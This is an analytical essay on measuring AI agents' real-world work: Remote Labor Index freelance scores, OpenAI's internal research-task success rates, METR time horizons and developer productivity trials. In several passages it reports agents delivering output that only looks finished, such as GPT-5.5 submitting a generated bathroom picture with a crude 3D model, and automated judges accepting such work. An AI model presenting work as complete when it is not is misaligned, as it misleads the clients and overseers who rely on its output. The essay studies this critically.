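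In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Manus's six projects were cheaper than average, so their combined value of $1,720 was 1.2% of the total. Most of the agents' successes were in sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more convincing: they reviewed every success themselves, and they found no wrong rejections when they re-examined 50 random projects. With a sample of 50, however, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, which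 would put the best automation rate at about 8% instead of 2.5%. Agents would still fail most projects, but the difference matters when researchers calculate growth from this starting point.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

| | GDPval, public subset | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220, from 44 occupations | 240, from 23 freelance categories |
| Median human working time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
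| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, web apps |
| Question for the grader | Which deliverable is better? | Would a client accept this as the commissioned work? |
| Average time per evaluation | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GDPval's precise requests explain some of the difference. GPT-5's win rate fell when OpenAI tested it with prompts less than half as long, which left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. But the Remote Labor Index's briefs also contain enough information to finish the project, and it excludes work that requires talking with a client.

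Task length does not consistently predict how well models perform. GPT-5 and the other models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety analysed its Remote Labor Index results in 2026, it found that agents did no worse on long freelance projects than on short ones.

GDPval is stricter than the Remote Labor Index in one respect, because a usable report loses if it is slightly worse than the professional's. But on the Remote Labor Index, a single critical flaw is enough to fail a project, however good the rest is. Most of the rejected work was not close to acceptable. One agent, for example, returned an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%.

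The type of work is probably the main reason. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, which a language model can write and check as text or simple images. To check an animation or a building design, an agent has to open it in the right program, look at it from several sides, and notice what a client would dislike. The 2025 agents were bad at this. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked from a command line and two when it could use a screen and mouse, though a difference this small may well be due to chance.

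Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so the Remote Labor Index score doesn't estimate how much freelance work AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of an otherwise identical benchmark and an agent completed half of the writing projects, an automation rate of 2.5% on everything else would become 12% overall. For GDPval, OpenAI instead selected occupations by their wages, whether or not models were already good at the work. Neither score is wrong, and much of the difference between them comes from these choices.

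### From 2.5% to 15.8%

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports much higher scores for three newer models. The project counts in this table are calculated from the percentages on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 | Earlier |
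| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | Earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | New, up to $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | New, up to $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | New, up to $150 per project |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and the later 15.8% to 38 out of 240. Nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model since.

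The researchers changed much more than the model between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 a computer-use agent had one hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both with an added tool for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. A second agent acted as a critical client, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for revision until it accepted them or the budget ran out.

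The Center for AI Safety reports that this critic improved the results but doesn't say by how much. It has not published scores for an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one. The full increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore can't be credited to the models alone.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more informative, because both ran in the new setup, using Claude Code with the critic and the same tools. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, which is over half of the 32 projects that separate Fable 5 from the original Manus. Fable 5 had three times the budget in dollars, but it also costs more per token, so it could use less than three times as many tokens. The better model probably accounts for most of the 18-project gain. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, because the model, the harness and the budget all changed at once.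 Running Opus 4.6 again in the new setup would show how much of that increase came from the model.

The larger budgets also affect whether an agent saves a client money. The average project cost $633 when a professional did it. At a success rate of 15.8%, an agent that spends more than $100 per attempt costs more than $633 per accepted project, not counting the cost of checking the failures. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150, but its average spending isn't public, so a higher automation rate does not yet show that it was cheaper than a freelancer.

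### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to replace it. The judge opens both deliverables in real programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers set its pass mark using four older agents, so that it passed about 3% of their projects overall, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then tried it on two models it had never seen:

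| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3 and GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9, but it ranked the agents in almost the same order as the human results did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order).

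A judge can pass the right number of projects while misjudging individual ones, for example by accepting five bad deliverables and rejecting five good ones. The newer models seem to have produced more work that looked finished but wasn't. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

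The automation rate grew about sixfold from the older agents to Opus 4.8 according to this judge, but 2.5-fold according to people. Relying on the judge would therefore have made practical value seem to rise much faster than it did. GDPval-AA may have a similar problem, so its ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the size of the differences between them. Its judges do have an easier job, though, because most of the deliverables are documents.

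Human evaluators could have a milder version of the same problem. In 2025 they needed only 11.4 minutes per project, partly because many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to take longer and agree less often as the work improved. If evaluators spent as little time on Fable 5's projects, some of the projects they accepted may contain faults that a client would find later.

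### No time horizon for freelance work

Freelancers recorded how long each project took, so the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate a time horizon as METR does. It couldn't, because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased.

METR's formula gives a useful time horizon only if success falls clearly as projects get longer. When success barely changes with length, a tiny change in the fitted slope β changes the horizon enormously. For example, suppose an agent completes 16% of ten-hour projects. If β is 0.05, meaning that success falls very slightly with length, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about four microseconds. If β is −0.05, meaning that success rises very slightly, the formula gives more than ten million years.

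The researchers explain the flat line by the variety of the work. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but is beyond current agents, while some digital art or code that would take a person hours takes an agent minutes. Longer projects could still be harder within each type of work. In an invented example, an agent completes 40% of short coding projects and 25% of long ones, but only 6% of short music projects and 2% of long ones. If coding makes up a fifth of the short projects and half of the long ones, the agent completes about 13% of projects at either length, so the overall line is flat.

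METR's time horizon of about a work week for the best agents therefore can't be applied to design or architecture. A client considering an agent for a project would learn more from agents' success rate on that kind of project than from how many hours such a project usually takes.

### Fast growth from a low starting point

The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% is more than a sixfold increase, but only 13 percentage points. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, the software benchmark, rose from about 23% to 80.3% in the eight months after its launch, a 3.5-fold increase of 57 points. Progress on freelance work therefore looks faster than progress on software when measured as a ratio, but much slower when measured in percentage points.

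A small starting score makes a ratio large, and Manus's score here rests on six successful projects. Fable 5's score would be less than five times as high as Manus's if Manus had completed eight projects, and more than nine times as high if it had completed four. Percentage points can understate progress, because scores on a benchmark of nearly impossible tasks rise by only a few points even when agents improve a lot.

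Odds, the number of successes per failure, treat low and high success rates symmetrically. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index and about fourteenfold on SWE-bench Pro. By this measure, agents improved faster on the software benchmark, though memorised solutions and faulty tests may account for part of that gain.

GDPval-AA allows a closer comparison, because it covers professional work and some of the same models. In early 2026 it had GPT-5.2 at 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399. By June, on its older scale, Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at 1769 and Opus 4.8 at 1890. Elo ratings are a logarithmic scale of odds, so the change on the Remote Labor Index can be converted to the same unit:

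| Newer model compared with older | Gain on GDPval-AA | Remote Labor Index | Same gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 compared with GPT-5.2 | 341 | 2.5% to 6.25% | 166 |
| Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.5 | 491 | 3.75% to 8.3% | 147 |

Acceptance by people rose about half as much as the GDPval-AA rating for the GPT models, and less than a third as much for the Claude models. Because so few projects succeeded, chance could explain nearly all of the gap between the two measures for the GPT models, but probably not for the Claude models. The newer models also had the better harness and the larger budget on the Remote Labor Index, so their gain there would probably have been even smaller under equal conditions. GDPval-AA's ratings could shift somewhat as new models joined, and its judges may have rated newer models too highly. Still, the comparison suggests that model-judged scores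 on document work rose faster than agents' ability to deliver finished freelance projects.

The choice of scale matters even more for forecasts. Suppose the change between October 2025 and July 2026 were repeated over the next eight or nine months. The automation rate would reach 29% in spring 2027 if it gained the same number of percentage points, 58% if its odds grew by the same factor, and 100% if the rate itself grew by the same factor.

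## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google: success in daily use

Benchmarks such as GDPval and METR's suite use tasks that an evaluator chose and prepared. OpenAI has also measured how well its coding agents do on tasks from its own researchers. In October 2026, the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. On METR's benchmark, the best models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a work week. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this gap between benchmarks and daily work is very large and growing. How fast it grows depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it.

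### From a session to a success rate

OpenAI first published the measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September with data from January to July. The data comes from sessions in which researchers use coding agents. An "agentic classifier", itself an agent, judges whether the work succeeded. OpenAI also estimates how long each task would have taken a person and sorts the tasks into bands by that estimate.

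Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fix an evaluation that keeps crashing. The agent traces the crash to a wrong file path, corrects the path and restarts the evaluation, which then finishes. The outcome is clear, so the classifier can record a success. If the job would have taken a person three hours, it belongs in the two-to-four-hour band. If the researcher had to point out the right file halfway through, that counts as an intervention. If the researcher instead asks which of five experiments looks most promising, there may be no outcome to check, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

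This rule biases the data towards work with a checkable result, a bias that critics also find in METR's tasks. OpenAI also drops data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The September success rates include tasks that a person helped with. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had at least one intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, instead leads with tasks that agents complete on their own. It extends the series to October and adds success rates by kind of work. Naam also mentions an updated methodology.

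The two posts' rates therefore don't form one series. In March, agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If more than half of all successes at that length needed help, as OpenAI reported in September, the total success rate in March would have been above 26%. This estimate assumes both posts count sessions the same way, which is doubtful because the method changed.

### What OpenAI found

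| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

The October agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. The table therefore shows, without curve fitting, that the length of task agents can complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

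The differences between kinds of work are larger than the gains over time:

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running a trained model for its users) | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT on the November post. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

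Monitoring is probably easier because the agent mostly reads measurements and reports when something looks wrong. Serving code has to be fast and correct on many machines at once, and a mistake may only show up under heavy load. Agents succeed much less often at launching training runs than at monitoring them, so an agent that can be trusted to monitor a run may still be a poor choice for launching it.

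In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning, such as choosing what to research, made up a very small fraction of that output.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google published similar data a few weeks after OpenAI's first post. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new frontier model on 30 September. According to Naam's November 2026 post, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the release included a chart very like OpenAI's, but for only one period. Google's data therefore give a level of success but no growth rate.

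Naam estimates that success drops below 80% once tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He doesn't mention doing the same for Google, so the difference may be weak evidence of whose agents are better.

He compares these lengths with estimates derived from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one can estimate a model's horizon from its index score. The estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, which works out to about nine hours and six hours. For comparison, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's chart at four hours.

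Both sides of these ratios are estimates. The benchmark side depends on a rule of thumb that Naam extends to newer models, and the company side on guesses about human working time. If each side were off by a factor of two, the ratio of 33 could be anywhere from about eight to 130, and even eight would be a big difference for anyone planning work around the benchmark estimate.

Naam also criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its fast version, agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that it overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. This criticism is weaker than the comparison with METR, because the scenario described an unusually fast takeoff and the group has since revised its forecasts.

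Naam recognises that growth matters more than the size of the gap. METR's latest data indicate that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a constant hundredfold gap, or about seven doublings, would put daily work about two years behind the benchmarks. Naam argues that the gap is not constant, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

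### Why the threshold changes the growth rate

OpenAI's success rates for the two bands are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. The arithmetic here is neither OpenAI's nor Naam's. Place each band at its geometric middle, which is 2.83 hours for tasks of two to four hours and 5.66 hours for tasks of four to eight. Then draw METR's logistic curve through the two points:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

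As before, *p* is the success rate, *t* the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and β the steepness. In March, the left-hand side is −1.208 for the shorter band and −1.901 for the longer one. The bands are exactly one doubling apart, so β is the difference between these values, 0.693, and *h* is 0.84 hours. In October, the values are −0.160 and −0.619 respectively, which give β = 0.459 and *h* = 2.22 hours.

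| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Based on the same four percentages, the 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon barely grew. Success rates rose more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On a flatter curve, reaching 80% success instead of 50% requires a larger drop in task length. The 80% horizon was two doublings below the 50% horizon in March and three in October, and this wider gap cancelled most of the gain at 80%.

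Over a year, the 50% line rises about fivefold and the 80% line about 1.6-fold, while METR's horizons grow tenfold. The gap therefore widens on either line, as Naam claims, but it would roughly double in a year at 50% and grow more than sixfold at 80%. Agents need about five doublings to get from 16 minutes to the nine hours that benchmarks suggest, which would take two years at the 50% line's pace and eight at the 80% line's.

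Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for work that nobody will check, but the slow growth at 80% is uncertain when estimated from these two bands alone. Sixteen minutes is about a tenth of the length in the middle of the nearest band, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data. OpenAI reports whole percentages, and rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from nine to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 20 in October, so it may have shrunk or more than doubled. Rounding affects the 50% horizon much less, leaving it at 43 to 58 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

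Success on shorter tasks would settle the matter. If the straight line holds, OpenAI's shorter bands should look like this:

| Estimated human time | March, predicted | October, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 minutes | 70% | 77% |
| 30–60 minutes | 54% | 68% |
| 1–2 hours | 37% | 57% |

A much larger rise on the shortest tasks would mean that the 80% horizon grew faster than the line suggests. Naam got his 16 minutes after raising OpenAI's number, so his unadjusted reading must be below the line's 16 minutes. That suggests agents do slightly worse on short tasks than the line predicts, which supports his view of how low the 80% horizon is but doesn't test its growth since March.

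Impossible requests also lower the 80% horizon. Suppose one request in ten fails whatever the agent does, because the instructions contradict each other or a tool is broken. Dividing OpenAI's rates by 0.9 gives the success rate on the remaining requests. On those, the 80% horizon rises from about 15 to 26 minutes and doubles every nine months, twice as fast as before the adjustment. The 50% horizon rises from one hour to three. Naam reports that his own adjustment for such failures leaves his overall conclusions much the same. On the two-band line, dividing by 0.9 clearly changes the growth rate, and more so at 80% than at 50%, because impossible requests make up half of the 20% of failures allowed at the 80% threshold.

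### Experts' hours and newcomers' hours

Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting human time. METR measures how long tasks take people new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might do in an hour what METR would count as a day's work. Naam's upper estimate for this effect is a factor of ten. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google, which need some other explanation.

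At 50% success, differences in timing could account for the whole gap, but only under the most favourable assumption. METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, and the line through OpenAI's October data gives 2.2 hours, a ratio of 18. That ratio is at the top of the range for METR's contractors, which is based on only a few issues.

This explanation also assumes that OpenAI's estimates refer to an expert's time, which is unclear. In September, OpenAI described task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If the estimates assume an ordinary programmer who has never seen the code, there is no difference in timing, and the agents really are that much worse at OpenAI's work than at METR's. OpenAI could find out by asking researchers to time themselves on a few dozen tasks that they would otherwise delegate.

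Lee points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and that their goals can change as people work on them. If a researcher changes the goal halfway through and tells the agent, that message could count as an intervention even if the agent had made no mistake. The goal of a benchmark task doesn't change unless its designers build the change in.

METR and the AI Futures Project don't seem to have answered Naam's post. The tests of judgement in METR's update of 20 November aren't a reply to him, because his post already mentions the update. Both groups had anticipated part of his argument. Naam credits METR with recognising the difference between experts' and newcomers' times, and *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark lengths might not carry over to real work. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations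 and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, had drawn the opposite conclusion from evidence inside AI companies. It relies on METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and finds this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Naam measures how often an agent finishes a task alone, whereas METR's assessment concerns how quickly a company's models improve. A research team could speed up a lot with agents that fail on half of their longer tasks, provided that people catch the failures easily and choose good projects. The evidence also comes from different companies. Anthropic has not published task-success data as detailed as OpenAI's, for which Naam criticises the company.

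### The tasks people choose to delegate

Researchers decide what to give an agent, and they presumably avoid work they expect it to ruin. The success rate on delegated tasks should therefore be higher than it would be on all research tasks of the same length. But when an attempt takes only a short message, it also makes sense to try tasks with a poor chance of success, which would lower the rate.

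These choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks during 2026. If the tasks within a band also became harder, for example because researchers stopped spelling out each step, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. The slow growth at 80% might have the same cause, since a 15-minute task delegated in October could well be harder than a 15-minute task delegated in March.

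A change in the mix of work could just as easily exaggerate progress. If an agent succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks in serving code, and monitoring made up a quarter of its work and serving code the rest, it would succeed 38.5% of the time overall. If monitoring grew to half of its work, its overall success rate would rise to 52%, even though the agent had not changed. This worry is realistic because OpenAI's September data show notable growth in monitoring and technical help, and agents are good at both. iXBT reports that OpenAI warned in November that changes in delegation may have affected its results.

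OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of requests from March, along with the code as it was then, and giving both to October's agents. Both generations of agents would then have attempted the same tasks from real work. The test would lose some realism, because no researcher would be there to answer questions or change the request.

Supervision has changed as well. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Someone who watches a single agent can correct its first mistake immediately, but the task then no longer counts as autonomous. With 16 agents running, the same person may not notice a mistake until the task ends. Some agents will recover without help and count as autonomous successes, while others will fail when a brief correction would have saved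 them. The measured success rate therefore depends partly on how closely researchers supervise their agents, and it isn't obvious whether less supervision raises or lowers it.

The classifier is another source of error. OpenAI's September post gives no error rate for it, and the Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted more than twice as many projects from new models as people did. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier accepted one in ten failed tasks and made no other errors, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October would be 40% instead of the reported 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, it would be 3% instead of 13%. A constant error like this makes agents look better than they are but understates their progress, because it inflates the early scores most.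 A classifier that grew more lenient as the work became more polished would overstate their progress.

Outsiders can't check any of this because the logs are private. OpenAI also had a public goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced in the September post that it had met that goal. This gives OpenAI a reason to prefer high success rates, though it also reported a low one, 25% on serving code.

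### High use despite frequent failure

OpenAI's researchers use these agents far more than an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would suggest. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. In the November post, OpenAI reports that agents' daily running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. These figures measure use rather than benefit, since researchers don't pay for the computation themselves and an agent that spends hours on the wrong approach increases both figures.

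Their answers to a survey are more direct evidence of value. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing resources. The trade was hypothetical, and people who work at an AI company may be unusually fond of its product. Still, answers this large suggest that the agents do more for them than save an occasional few minutes.

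The time saved on long tasks explains much of this enthusiasm. By the same calculation as for GDPval, but ignoring the agent's own working time, the average saving is

*w* · *H* − *R*

where *w* is the success rate, *H* the person's own working time and *R* the time needed to write the request and check the result. Take a task of 5.66 hours, the middle of OpenAI's longest reported band, and suppose that *R* is 30 minutes. With March's success rate of 13%, the researcher saves about 14 minutes. With October's 35%, the saving is 89 minutes. The success rate rose 2.7-fold but the time saved rose sixfold, because the cost of checking stayed the same. A 16-minute task with an 80% success rate and five minutes of checking saves less than eight minutes.

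So the tasks that agents usually fail may well account for most of the time saved. Researchers can accept frequent failure in many experiments, where a failed attempt does little harm, but not in code that serves millions of users.

Some signs that agents are useful at OpenAI don't depend on the company's classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that didn't work. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Both declines are consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

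OpenAI expects research to speed up less than these measures suggest. As agents take over the easy parts, the parts they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace. Choosing ideas is still one of those parts. According to iXBT's account of the November post, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

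## Software developers: what agents add to finished output

OpenAI's logs show how often an agent finished a task, but not how much the researcher would have done that week without one. Measuring that requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it, which several groups have done for software development. Developers were slower with AI in early 2025 and have probably been faster with it since then, but the gains are much smaller in shipping software that people use than in writing code.

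### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 developers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. The developers picked 246 tasks of an hour or two each from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported their time at the end. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

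Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. On these averages, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it, but the developer would have guessed about 149.

The slowdown result is out of date because agents have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers already knew the code and agents save such people less time. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many productivity claims rest on people's own estimates.

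### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data an unreliable measure of how much AI helps.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
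| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The estimates also probably understate AI's benefit, because the developers who expected the most from it declined to take part. METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier, but it thinks developers declined mainly because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

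Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks can make the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. For example, if a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, the true average saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures 5%.

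It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the estimates. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers started an unrelated task while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up.

In an outside reanalysis of the trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations therefore partly predicted the gains, so AI would probably have sped up the tasks they withheld by more than average. The speed-up on those tasks could even exceed 12%, because they may have been more suited to AI than any that developers were willing to submit.

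The slowdown of early 2025 has probably gone, but these data don't show how large the current speed-up is. METR claimed more than the data support in its progress report that winter, writing that recent models cause "material acceleration".

METR doesn't seem to have published a newer randomised result. It has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop them from picking tasks strategically. But a developer who won't do one task without AI is even less likely to accept weeks without it. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks might too, though these would be less realistic than the tasks on developers' own to-do lists.

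### A company that asked for twice the output

Companies have records from before and after their developers took up AI, so researchers can use them to study developers who will no longer work without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

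The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compare each developer with their own past. In simplified form, their model is

log *y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β · *A*ᵢₜ + error

where *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer *i* in month *t*, αᵢ is the developer's usual level, δₜ captures whatever affected everyone that month, and *A*ᵢₜ is 1 if the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. Say a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 10 to 12. The developer would have reached 24 by following the same trend, so the model credits AI with a factor of 30 ÷ 24, or 1.25.

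The preferred version also includes how much AI-written code each developer has accumulated. It gives an immediate gain of about 12% on adoption, and output of 1.46 times the original at the level of use in April 2026. The 12% estimate is more reliable than the 1.46 estimate, which may partly reflect the effect of output on use, since developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI very probably raised output at this company, but a range from about 15% to 50% seems fairer than any single figure.

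He et al. describe their results as an upper bound rather than a typical figure for the industry, because the company they studied paid for AI tools without limits on seats or tokens and encouraged experiments. "Upper bound" refers to this choice of company and doesn't mean that nobody could gain more.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Bug fixes rose more than new features, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

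Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. This fits METR's first trial, where all the developers worked on mature projects. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from better models, because use rose steeply across the company during the same period that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out. When He and colleagues tested a fake release date in August 2025, they found an "effect" as large as for the real releases. For comparison, METR's 50% time horizon for the best models rose from about two hours in spring 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Time horizon and output per developer are too different to compare as a ratio, but output per developer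 clearly didn't grow sixfold.

### Who reviewed the code

Pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times what it had been, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
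| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares mean that roughly nine times as many pull requests a month went through without human review. Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving changes without comment.

This makes the merge count a weaker measure of value. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and a reviewer with twice the usual load would presumably miss more of the faults that led to those rejections. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate wouldn't show whether working code will be hard to change later.

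Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, though $856 a month is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

### From lines of code to releases

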